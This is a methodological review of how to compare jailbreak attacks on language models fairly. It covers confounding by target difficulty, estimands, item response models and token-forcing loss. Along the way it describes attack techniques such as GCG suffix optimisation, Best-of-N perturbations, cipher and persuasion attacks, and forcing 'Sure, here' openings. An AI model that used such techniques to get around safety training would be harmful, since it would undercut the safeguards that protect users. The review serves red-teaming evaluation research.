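# Controlling for target difficulty when comparing jailbreak and adversarial attacks on language models

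## Why attacks must be compared on targets of equal difficulty

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to decline requests such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and researchers build jailbreaks to test how well that training holds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) sorts the methods into three broad families. In the first, another language model rewrites the request over several rounds. In the second, the attacker disguises the request with a cipher or another encoding. The third is optimisation attacks, which search numerically for text that makes the model comply.

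*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known optimisation attack. GCG adds a short run of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to the request and repeatedly replaces them, guided by the model's gradients, to lower the token-forcing loss, which is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to a chosen string. For a harmful request, that string is the opening of a compliant answer, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue.

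A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether the response counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic judges: a keyword rule that accepts any response free of stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and a general-purpose language model that scores each response for refusal, specificity and convincingness. Attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Hmong succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the keyword rule and 2.7% according to the scoring model.

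The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets on which the judge records a success. For $n$ requests, with up to $K$ responses to each, a common version is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of the } K \text{ responses to request } i \text{ passes the judge}\right].$$

The denominator counts requests, not responses, so a request on which one of 25 responses passes adds as much to the rate as a request on which all 25 pass.

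These rates are mostly used to make comparisons. Maple and colleagues describe how new papers take the headline ASR of an earlier attack as the baseline to beat, although that number reflects only one of the attack's many configurations. Policy documents compare rates over time. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites declining success rates for prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads) as a sign that training against attacks has improved. Either comparison can mislead if one rate comes from harder targets than the other.

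### Three things called a target

"Target" has three meanings in this literature, and a target can be hard in each sense. A target request is the harmful request that the attacker wants the model to fulfil; papers also call it a goal, a behaviour or a base prompt. A target string is an exact sequence of tokens that an optimisation attack tries to make the model output. The target model is the model under attack. A single run of GCG against a harmful request involves all three. The model may output the target string and then nothing useful, or it may fulfil the request in different words.

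Zou and colleagues built the AdvBench benchmark to test GCG and divided it into 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings of 3 to 44 tokens. An attack succeeds on an instruction if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out, and on a string only if the model outputs it exactly. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier optimisation attack, on the first 100 items of each half, and gave both attacks the same number of steps and the same number of candidate replacements per step.

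| ASR, one attack per target | Strings, Vicuna-7B | Requests, Vicuna-7B | Strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

On Vicuna, GCG leads AutoPrompt by 63 points when the targets are strings and by 4 points when they are requests. Both attacks succeed on nearly all the requests, which leaves little room for a difference between them. Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because the success rule and the set-up also differ between strings and requests. The optimised tokens make up the entire prompt for strings, but follow the request for requests. On Llama 2, AutoPrompt succeeds far less often on the strings than on the requests, whereas GCG does about equally well on both. Difficulty therefore cannot be assigned to a target alone. Here it means how unlikely success is on a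 target, given a stated model, attack or group of attacks, budget and judge.

Target models differ in difficulty at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that rewords requests with persuasion techniques, using the same 50 AdvBench requests on three small open-weight models. A language model judged the attack successful on 22% of the requests with Llama 2, 36% with Qwen3 and 100% with Vicuna. The same language model also wrote the rewordings, so the absolute rates deserve some caution, but this was true for all three targets. Vicuna was also easier without any attack, fulfilling 24% of the unchanged requests while the other two models fulfilled none. Target models also change over time. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. An attack published this year and tested on a current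 model may therefore have a lower success rate than its predecessor had on an older model, and still be the stronger attack.

### How an uneven mix of targets reverses a ranking

In an invented example, two attacks, A and B, are tested on easy and hard requests with the same model, judge and budget. B is better on both kinds of request, but its developers tested it on a harder set.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
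|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard requests | 20% | 30% |
| Requests in the test | 80 easy, 20 hard | 40 easy, 60 hard |
| Successes | 72 + 4 = 76 | 38 + 18 = 56 |
| Reported ASR | 76% | 56% |
| ASR on an even mix | 55% | 62.5% |

A reader who sees only the reported rates will conclude that A is the stronger attack by 20 points. The arithmetic behind the error is simple. If a share $w$ of the requests is easy, and an attack succeeds on easy requests at rate $e$ and on hard ones at rate $h$, then

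$$\text{ASR} = w\,e + (1-w)\,h,$$

and only $e$ and $h$ have anything to do with the attack. On B's mix of requests, A would have scored 48%. So A's lead of 20 points consists of 28 points that it owes to easier requests, minus 8 points by which it is the weaker attack.

A larger experiment would not help, because with ten times as many requests in the same proportions, the expected rates would still be 76% and 56%. The researchers would only become more confident in the wrong ranking. Even at 100 requests per attack, the usual test for a difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.003. The difference between the rates is real, but it is a mistake to attribute it to the attacks.

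Epidemiologists call this confounding. *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* defines it as a systematic difference between the groups compared that distorts the true association between exposure and outcome. Simpson's paradox is the extreme case, in which the pooled result is the opposite of the result in every subgroup. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) recounts a real comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a less invasive procedure that removes the stone through a puncture. Open surgery succeeded more often for both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). It succeeded less often over all patients (78.0% against 82.6%) because 263 of its 350 patients had large stones, compared with 80 of the 350 who had the other procedure.

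B would have ranked above A on any mix of requests, provided that both attacks faced the same mix, because B was better on both easy and hard requests. The size of its lead would still have depended on the mix, from 5 points if every request were easy to 10 if every request were hard. If B had succeeded on 85% of easy requests instead of 95%, A would have been better on easy requests and B on hard ones. A would then have come out ahead on any shared set in which more than two-thirds of the requests were easy. In that case, ranking the two attacks overall would require first deciding which mix of requests matters, which depends on what the ASR is supposed to measure.

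### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of that question. This position paper draws on inferential statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy.

Suppose a clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or to standard care, and after three years 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. The claim that the first group had a higher survival rate is descriptive. It concerns only the people in the trial, and nobody will dispute it. The claim that the treatment would also do better among patients outside the trial is inferential, because it treats the two figures as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. The claim that the treatment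 is superior is evaluative, and it also requires three-year survival to be a good measure of superiority, given side effects and perhaps cost. If 65% and 40% are instead the success rates of a new jailbreak and an older one, a paper that calls the new jailbreak more effective is also making an inferential and an evaluative claim, usually without spelling them out.

The underlying quantity that a reported rate is meant to estimate is the estimand. In the trial it is the probability of surviving three years in the population of interest. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues define it through what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

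- success criteria $s$, an ideal rule that says for any response whether it really is the undesirable behaviour in question;
- a goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which says what harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each kind carries;
- conditions $\mathcal{C}$, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as access to the model's weights.

Take an attack that turns each request $P$ into a new prompt $\tau(P)$ and collects one response from the target model $L$. Its estimand is the probability that a request drawn from the goal distribution ends in a true success:

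$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P) = 1\,\right].$$

Experimenters cannot compute $\alpha$ directly. Instead, they measure the ASR, using a fallible judge in place of $s$ and a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$. A comparison of two attacks is a claim about their values of $\alpha$, with the two ASRs as evidence.

The paper then states two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. If the trial had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care, a larger sample would not have fixed the comparison, because more people survive two years than three whatever the treatment. The paper finds the same problem in published jailbreak research, where one attack was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and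 its rival on a single response. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its own estimand. A trial that recorded many deaths as survivals would fail this condition even if it followed both groups for the same three years.

Confidence intervals and significance tests don't address either condition. They measure how much a rate would vary from sample to sample, but these failures are systematic.

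### Where difficulty enters each condition

Difficulty affects conceptual coherence through the goal distribution. If the estimands for two attacks are defined over different distributions, one with more easy requests, they differ for a reason unrelated to the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point about comparing success rates across kinds of harm. Studies often report that a model is more vulnerable on one topic than on another, but they rarely calibrate the difficulty of the requests, which may amount to a "novice" test on adult content and a "graduate level" test on hate speech. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between attacks.

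A difference between two topics is meaningful, even though one topic's requests may be easier targets, if each distribution reflects the harmful requests that users of a deployed system actually send. The difference then describes how often the system misbehaves in practice, and difficulty is part of what the researcher wants to measure. This reasoning seldom justifies comparing two attacks on different requests, because a claim about their relative strength is about what each attack would do to the same requests.

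Even when everyone agrees on the goal distribution, measurement validity can fail because the list of requests may misrepresent that distribution's difficulty. In the worked example, suppose that both teams set out to estimate success on an even mix of easy and hard requests. The estimands are then coherent, at 55% for A and 62.5% for B. But A's list has too many easy requests, so its measured success rate is 21 points above its estimand, while B's has too many hard ones, so its rate is 6.5 points below. A list can also be too easy because some of its requests are not really harmful, a problem found in a review of one widely used set of 160 requests.

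The same pair of numbers, 76% and 56%, can fail either condition, depending on what the two teams meant to measure. If each team meant to measure success on its own mix of requests, both measured it correctly, but the comparison is incoherent, and no calculation can help until someone chooses a common distribution. If both meant to measure success on an even mix, the comparison is coherent but the measurements are biased. The teams can then reweight their results, provided they recorded the outcome of each request and can tell the easy requests from the hard ones. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such repairs are often impossible after the fact because few studies log their data in enough detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study.

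This framework does not strictly require identical targets, because it treats an identical procedure as neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, an evaluator measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different tests for English and French. By the same logic, an evaluator could compare two attacks on different requests after showing that the two sets are equally hard for the purpose. That is difficult to show, so a shared set of requests is the more obvious solution.

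Using the same requests for every attack fixes only the goal distribution. Difficulty also depends on the success criteria and the conditions. A model may refuse a request on the first attempt but comply on the fiftieth, and a judge may make more mistakes on one attack's responses than on another's. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on the same 50 requests. The attack that ranked first under the keyword rule ranked last under the scoring model, and two other attacks swapped ranks when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

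## What makes a harmful request hard, and how difficulty is measured

An attack can fail because the model refuses the request or because it cannot answer it well. A small model that no longer refuses a technical request may still produce only vague or wrong advice. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the judge. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) accepted any response with information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete, so inability adds little to difficulty in its results. Inability adds more under StrongREJECT, a scoring method that rates specificity and convincingness separately from refusal (*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, 2026).

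The attack itself can also make a model unable to comply. With a cipher, for example, the model has to decode the request before it can answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists failure to decode or follow a transformed prompt among the possible reasons some systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Similarly, when Hughes and colleagues played spoken requests at more than three times normal speed, success fell to nearly zero on every model, probably because the models could no longer make out the words.

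The distinction matters because most attacks target a model's willingness to answer, not its ability. Wrapping a request in a fictional story may overcome a refusal, but it does not add to the model's knowledge of chemistry. If the model cannot answer a request, every attack fails on it, and a target set with many such requests makes strong and weak attacks look alike. A researcher could identify these requests by testing them on a version of the model without refusal training. The usual measures of difficulty do not separate unwillingness from inability.

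### Success without an attack

The direct-request baseline is the success rate when the requests go to the model unchanged. It takes little compute to measure, and because it involves no attack, it cannot favour any of the attacks being compared. It works best on permissive models such as Vicuna, which fulfil some unchanged requests and refuse others.

On better-defended models, the baseline success rate is too close to zero to tell requests apart. Hughes and colleagues sent each of 159 requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a standard benchmark of harmful requests, once to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and once to Gemini 1.5 Pro. One request succeeded on Claude (0.6%) and none on Gemini. By this measure, the other 158 requests are equally hard for Claude, although an attack later succeeded on some within a few attempts and failed thousands of times on others.

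Repeating each unchanged request gives a finer measure. With 500 tries per request at a sampling temperature of 1, which lets the model's answers vary, the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro was about 7%. But difficulty without an attack differs from difficulty under one. In the MLCommons benchmark, baseline rates ranged from 1.56% to 20.31% across hazard types, while attacked rates for the same requests ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66%.

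### Attempts until the first success

Difficulty can also mean the number of attempts an attack needs. Best-of-N suits this measure because it is simple: it makes small random changes to a request, such as altering capitalisation, and sends one version after another until a response passes the judge. In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues ran it on the 159 requests with a limit of 10,000 attempts each, and ranked the requests by $N$, the number of attempts before the first success. Requests for which no attempt succeeded were tied as the hardest.

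Hughes and colleagues then compared the models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models, but only 0.3 to 0.5 between the others and a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. They take this as a sign that circuit breaking protects in a different way from ordinary refusal training. Ties among unbroken requests probably don't fully explain the lower correlation, because about half the requests went unbroken on both this model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they do not single out Gemini as an exception.

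Correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 are higher than they look, because $N$ is a noisy measure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(N = k) = p\,(1-p)^{k-1},$$

which has a mean of $1/p$ and a standard deviation almost as large. A request with $p = 1\%$ needs 100 attempts on average, but in 90% of runs the number will fall anywhere between 6 and 299. Two runs on the same model therefore disagree as well. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.78 and 0.86. If that is typical of the other models, the usual correction for noise would raise a correlation of 0.7 between two models to roughly 0.85.

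The models agreed less on absolute difficulty. Pearson correlations of $\log N$, which compare the sizes of the differences and not just their order, were generally lower than the rank correlations, and $N$ for a single request often varied by several orders of magnitude between runs. The lower correlations must come from noise, from differences between models that vary by request, or from the treatment of unbroken requests, which have no finite $N$. A uniform difference in robustness would not lower them, because if one model took ten times as many attempts to break as another on every request, the Pearson correlation of $\log N$ would still be 1.

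The values of $N$ were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many requests needing 10 to 100 attempts as 100 to 1,000. There was no natural boundary between easy and hard requests, so any cut-off is arbitrary.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that some requests are inherently harder, whatever the target model. Their evidence supports this for one attack and one judging procedure, but it does not show that the same requests would be hard for a different attack.

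Average effort is even less informative about individual requests. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 13.68 optimisation rounds for an attack that runs for more rounds on harder requests, so a few very hard requests could pull the mean far above the typical number. The paper's claim of 100% success on 40 models also needs independent confirmation, because it relies on the paper's own scorer, whose criteria closely resemble those that steer the attack.

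### Success across a panel of attacks

Averaging over several attacks makes the measure less dependent on any one of them. *HarmBench* defines the attack success rate separately for each combination of a request $y$, an attack $g$ and a target model $f$. For a panel $G$ of attacks, the average for one request is

$$\bar{A}(y, f) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \text{ASR}(y, g, f),$$

and a low average means a hard request.

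Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, put 30 requests into each of 18 fixed jailbreak templates and sampled 100 responses to each of the 540 combinations, on four small open-weight models. On average, some requests were easier than others across the templates, and some templates worked better than others across the requests. Averaging matters because if a request counts as broken when any template ever succeeds, all 30 requests were broken on three of the four models, and the differences in difficulty disappear.

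A difficulty score averaged over several attacks still depends on which attacks are included. If ten are variants of role-play and one is a cipher, the score mostly measures how hard a request is for role-play attacks. Adding more role-play templates makes that measurement more precise, but it doesn't show how hard the request is for other kinds of attack.

### Estimates from the model's output distribution

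Kapoor and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no attack and no successful response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a model that refuses a request still gives some probability to answers in which it complies. They call the total probability of harmful continuations harmful reachability. For a prompt $x$, continuations $y$ of $L$ tokens and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for harmful text,

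$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,J(x,\,y)=1} p(y \mid x).$$

The sum has too many terms to compute, so they approximate it with a small tree. Starting from the prompt, they keep the most likely next tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two, and repeat this along each branch for eight tokens. This produces at most 256 openings. A language model judges each one, and the estimate is the combined probability of those judged harmful. If two tokens always covered 99%, the tree would hold at least $0.99^8$, or about 92%, of the total probability. Two tokens will often cover less than that, and the estimate leaves out any harmful openings outside the tree.

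On 100 plain requests, all four models refused every time when they gave their single most likely response, but their reachability differed widely.

| Target model | Success, plain requests | Reachability, plain requests | Success, any of 18 templates | Highest reachability, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
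| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

Reachability predicts how often a given prompt will succeed. To validate the measure, Kapoor and colleagues compared it with the sampled success rates over the 540 combinations. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.53 on Llama to 0.73 on Qwen2.5-7B, and the association remained positive after they allowed for differences between requests and between templates.

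It is less clear that reachability on a plain request predicts how hard that request will be for an attack. The validation measured reachability only on requests already inside attack templates. In the table, Mistral's reachability on plain requests was about 50 times that of either Qwen model, but with the templates it was lower than theirs. If plain reachability can rank models in the wrong order, it may do the same for requests.

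Eight tokens are also too few to show whether the model can answer well. Kapoor and colleagues used reachability to guide an attack that searches many candidate prompts. On a DeepSeek model, the search found at least one successful prompt in 73.3% of runs, but the prompt with the highest reachability succeeded in only 31.7%. Reachability seems to measure how likely the model is to begin a harmful answer better than it measures the quality of that answer. It also requires token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

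### The Rasch model

A measure of difficulty becomes more useful with a model of how difficulty combines with the strength of an attack. The simplest candidate comes from educational testing. In the Rasch model, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) states it, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty. With attacks as the respondents and harmful requests as the items, this becomes

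$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that attack $i$ succeeds on request $j$, $\theta_i$ is the strength of the attack and $b_j$ the difficulty of the request. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. An attack whose strength equals the request's difficulty succeeds half the time, and an attack one unit stronger succeeds 73% of the time. Only differences matter, so the researcher has to fix the zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero. Extended versions add terms for other influences, such as the severity of the judge.

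Under the Rasch model, the gap in log-odds between two attacks is the same on every request, even though the gap in percentage points varies. In the invented example of attacks A and B, B's lead grew from 5 percentage points on easy requests (95% against 90%) to 10 on hard ones (30% against 20%), but in log-odds it fell from 0.75 to 0.54, so the model fits this example fairly well. It cannot fit the variation in which B succeeded on only 85% of easy requests, because B then trails A on easy requests but leads on hard ones, and the model doesn't allow the ranking of two attacks to change between requests.

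### Whether one ordering of difficulty fits every attack

The Rasch model also implies that requests have the same order of difficulty for every attack. A common alternative, the two-parameter model, relaxes this by multiplying the right-hand side by a discrimination $a_j$, which says how sharply request $j$ separates strong attacks from weak ones:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j).$$

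Suppose one request has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, and a second has $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. A weak attack with $\theta = -1$ succeeds 38% of the time on the first and 5% on the second. A strong attack with $\theta = 2$ succeeds 73% of the time on the first and 95% on the second, so the second request is harder than the first only for the weak attack.

Researchers have fitted item response models to safety benchmarks, with language models as the respondents. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used responses from up to 192 models to eight benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, chose the two-parameter model over Rasch because items differed so much in discrimination.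 Both papers treat a safe response as the correct answer, so their "difficult" items are those on which even fairly safe models misbehave, which makes them the easy targets for an attacker.

Measuring difficulty may also take more than one scale. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' results across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. AdvBench and HarmBench, which both consist of harmful requests, fell under different factors. Their requests may be hard for different reasons, or the split may come from how the benchmarks are scored, since AdvBench shared its factor with the only other benchmark scored by matching strings.

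In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the responses of 79 language models to jailbreak prompts, and used it to predict from a few prompts how often jailbreaks would succeed against a new model. With five prompts, the prediction was off by 12.5 percentage points on average, and combining it with other methods reduced the error to 10.8 points. Here too, the models are the respondents. Each item is a finished prompt that combines a request with an attack, so its difficulty depends on both.

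No published item-response model appears to treat attacks as respondents and requests as items. The closest is the regression Kapoor and colleagues used to account for differences among requests and among templates. It has much the same form as a Rasch model with reachability added, but they did not use it to test whether requests rank in the same order of difficulty under every template.

One obstacle is that comparisons include few attacks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had far more respondents than any comparison of attacks, and still found their estimates of discrimination unstable. They split the models into two halves and took the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 38% of their discrimination, or 76% once the fitting procedure penalised extreme values. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which audits HarmBench with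 similar methods, uses a simpler statistical model partly because it includes few language models. A study with eight attacks, or even 18, is very unlikely to be able to estimate a separate discrimination for each request. If every attack succeeds on a request, or none does, even its difficulty has no finite estimate.

Largely the same requests were hard for both versions of a search attack that Kapoor and colleagues tested, one guided by a judge and the other by reachability. In 120 paired runs against Mistral-7B, both versions succeeded 65 times and neither did 31 times. If the outcomes had been unrelated, both would have succeeded about 49 times. The judge-guided version alone succeeded in 14 runs and the reachability-guided version alone in 10. Chance could explain these 24 disagreements, since running the same attack twice can also give different results. However, two versions of one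 attack should be expected to agree. When Hughes and colleagues compared Best-of-N on text, images and audio, the rankings of requests agreed only moderately.

A single ranking of requests by difficulty is probably a fair approximation for attacks that work in similar ways, but it is doubtful for attacks as different as a cipher and a role-play. A researcher with enough attacks can check it by estimating difficulty separately from two dissimilar groups of attacks and comparing the rankings. Repeated runs of the same attacks would show how much disagreement to expect from noise.

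### Measuring difficulty with an attack under comparison

If requests are classed as hard because an established attack fails on them, using those requests to compare a new attack with the established one is circular.

Suppose two equally strong attacks, A and B, each succeed on 80% of 50 easy requests and 20% of 50 hard ones. A researcher who does not know which requests are which runs A once and labels the 50 requests it fails on as hard. These will typically be 40 hard requests and 10 easy ones on which A failed by chance.

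| | 50 requests on which A failed | 50 requests on which A succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A, original run | 0% | 100% |
| B | 32% | 68% |
| A, fresh run | 32% | 68% |

B seems to beat A by 32 points on hard requests and lose to it by 32 points on easy ones. A paper that reported only the results on hard requests would show a large improvement that doesn't exist.

Scoring A on a fresh run removes this error, which comes from counting A's bad luck twice, but the set of requests still reflects A's particular weaknesses. If A does badly on long requests, the ones it fails on will tend to be long no matter how often the researcher reruns it. B may do badly on short requests, but a set chosen this way is designed to expose only A's weaknesses.

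It is safer to measure difficulty with attacks that are not part of the comparison. The Best-of-N ranking could reasonably sort requests for a comparison of two other attacks, but not for one that includes Best-of-N. The outside attacks should also be varied, because a panel that resembles A will select requests that are hard for attacks like A. Fitting a Rasch model to all the attacks at once treats them symmetrically, but in a small study each attack still has a large influence on the difficulties used to judge it. Leaving each attack out when estimating the difficulties for its own evaluation removes that influence but makes the estimates noisier. Direct requests and reachability avoid the circularity, though neither has yet been shown to predict how hard a plain request will be for an attack.

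## The difficulty of forcing a specified output

An exact target string is easier to score than a harmful request, because the output either matches the string or it doesn't, and no judge has to assess its quality. The token-forcing loss adds a finer measure, showing how close an attack came even when it failed. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI coding agents designed new optimisation attacks, defines the loss for a target string $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and attack tokens $x$ as

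$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\,(t_i \mid C(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $C(x)$ is everything the model reads before it answers, including the attack tokens and any system prompt. Each term is the negative log-probability of the next token in the string, given the tokens before it. A model sampled at temperature 1 outputs the whole string with probability $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, so a loss of 0 means certainty and a loss of 2.3 means a 10% chance.

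Researchers often divide the sum by $T$ to get an average per token, and papers do not always make clear which version they report. *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum, but its results only make sense as averages. The weakest attacks on Llama 2 have losses of about 14. If Llama 2 spread its probability evenly over its 32,000 tokens, the average loss would be 10.4, so an average of 14 means the attack achieved nothing. As a sum over ten tokens, 14 would mean that the model gave each target token a probability of about 25%, which is implausible for a failed attack.

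A lower loss does not guarantee success. Tests that require an exact string usually use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most likely token at every step. Suppose the model gives each of the first nine tokens of a string a probability of 99%, but gives the tenth only 10% and some other token 90%. The average loss is 0.24, and the attack fails. If the model instead gives each of the ten tokens 60%, the average loss is higher, at 0.51, but the attack succeeds.

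The loss depends on the string as well as on the optimiser. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest loss that any input of the allowed length could achieve for a given string and model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}^* + \left[\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^*\right].$$

No optimiser can reduce the first term. The second term is the amount by which the optimiser fell short, and it may also be larger for strings that make the search harder. An experiment measures only the sum of the two terms. With 15 attack tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $4 \times 10^{67}$ possible inputs, too many to find $\mathcal{L}^*$ by trying them all. A high loss can therefore mean either that the optimiser is weak or that no input of that length can force the string.

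### Longer strings need longer attacks

If the average loss stays at 0.1 per token, a model will output a 10-token string in 37% of samples but a 40-token string in only 2%.

Length also limits how many strings attacks can force, however good the optimiser is. Under greedy decoding, each input produces exactly one output. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ possible attacks of $L$ tokens and $V^T$ possible strings of $T$ tokens. If the rest of the input is fixed, attacks of $L$ tokens can therefore force at most a fraction $V^{L-T}$ of these strings. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so attacks one token shorter than the string can force at most one string in 32,000. This limit is severe for random strings, but ordinary sentences are much more predictable, so a short input can sometimes force a longer sentence.

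Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, measured how the length of the target string affected an attack's success on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They tried to make the model output each of 574 harmful strings from AdvBench with a 20-token prompt, spending at most one dollar per string. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of strings of 20 tokens or fewer, but the success rate fell sharply for strings longer than the prompt.

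They proposed two explanations. A 20-token prompt may have too little room to encode a longer string. It also cannot hold a full copy of the string, and their attack started from the target string, repeated as often as it would fit. To test whether prompt length was responsible, they reran the attack with a 40-token prompt on the 39 strings longer than 20 tokens on which it had failed. They doubled the spending limit because each query cost about twice as much. All 39 attacks succeeded, at an average cost of 41 cents.

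The second run shows that the strings could be forced, but not which explanation is right, because a 40-token prompt has more room and can also hold a full copy of the string. The starting point clearly mattered a lot. The repeated string solved 161 of the 574 targets before any optimisation, whereas the attack succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings when it started from random tokens.

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, varied the length of both the target and the attack. They tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output a fixed sequence of digits, which is harmless but an unusual reply from a chat model. To calculate the attack success rate, they sampled 50 responses to each attack and averaged how much of the target string each response contained, rather than counting the share of targets broken. A response with half the digits therefore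 earned partial credit.

Longer target sequences needed more attack tokens, and Geiping and colleagues thought the number of attack tokens might grow faster than the length of the target. They could not establish the exact relationship because the randomness of the search added a lot of noise, and they expected the relationship to depend on the quality of the optimiser.

The counting limit does not explain their results. Their demonstration of a 15-digit target used 256 attack tokens, although there are only $10^{15}$ such targets, fewer than the number of possible four-token attacks. Shorter attacks may well exist that the optimiser did not find, or too few distinct inputs may make the model produce the target. Both studies used models that are now old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the counting limit applies to any model.

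The length of the target string therefore matters mainly relative to the length of the attack. If two papers use the same target strings but one allows 20 attack tokens and the other 40, their targets are not equally hard.

### One opening can suit some models better than others

For harmful requests, the target string is the opening of a compliant answer, and almost all the target strings supplied with HarmBench begin with "Sure, here". A model that would naturally begin its answer differently is harder to force to produce this opening, even if it is no less likely to comply with the request.

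Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which first appeared in March 2025, used a harmless prompt to separate the wording from the harm. They asked for a blog post about a programming library and measured each model's loss on a HarmBench-style opening, both for the first word and averaged over the whole phrase. There was no attack, and no model had a safety reason to refuse. The losses still differed widely, a sign that the opening did not suit every model equally well. They were extremely high for several models with extra safety training, including versions trained with circuit breaking and two forms of adversarial training. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the training data for these models probably contained similar openings as examples of what to avoid.

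The test used only one prompt and one phrase, so it cannot show how large the effect is in general. It does show that a high loss on such an opening is not by itself evidence that a model resists harmful requests. A model may have learned to avoid a particular phrase but still comply using different wording.

This can distort comparisons of attacks as well as models. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, is fairly robust to other attacks that use the standard target strings. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request and relies much less on a target string. If PAIR beats GCG on R2D2, part of its lead may come from the difficulty of forcing GCG's target string. An experimenter could make the comparison of the two attacks more informative by giving GCG an opening that is more natural for R2D2. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that fitting the target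 to the model improves attacks. However, using a different opening for each model makes it harder to compare loss values between models.

Leaving out a single invisible token can make a target string harder to force. Llama 2 starts every response with a token that represents white space, and the experimenter has to add it to the target string by hand. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests with and without this token, counting a request as broken if the prompt from any step worked. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91% of requests with the token and 63% without it. An experimenter who omitted the token for only one of two attacks would measure a large difference between them even if they were equally effective.

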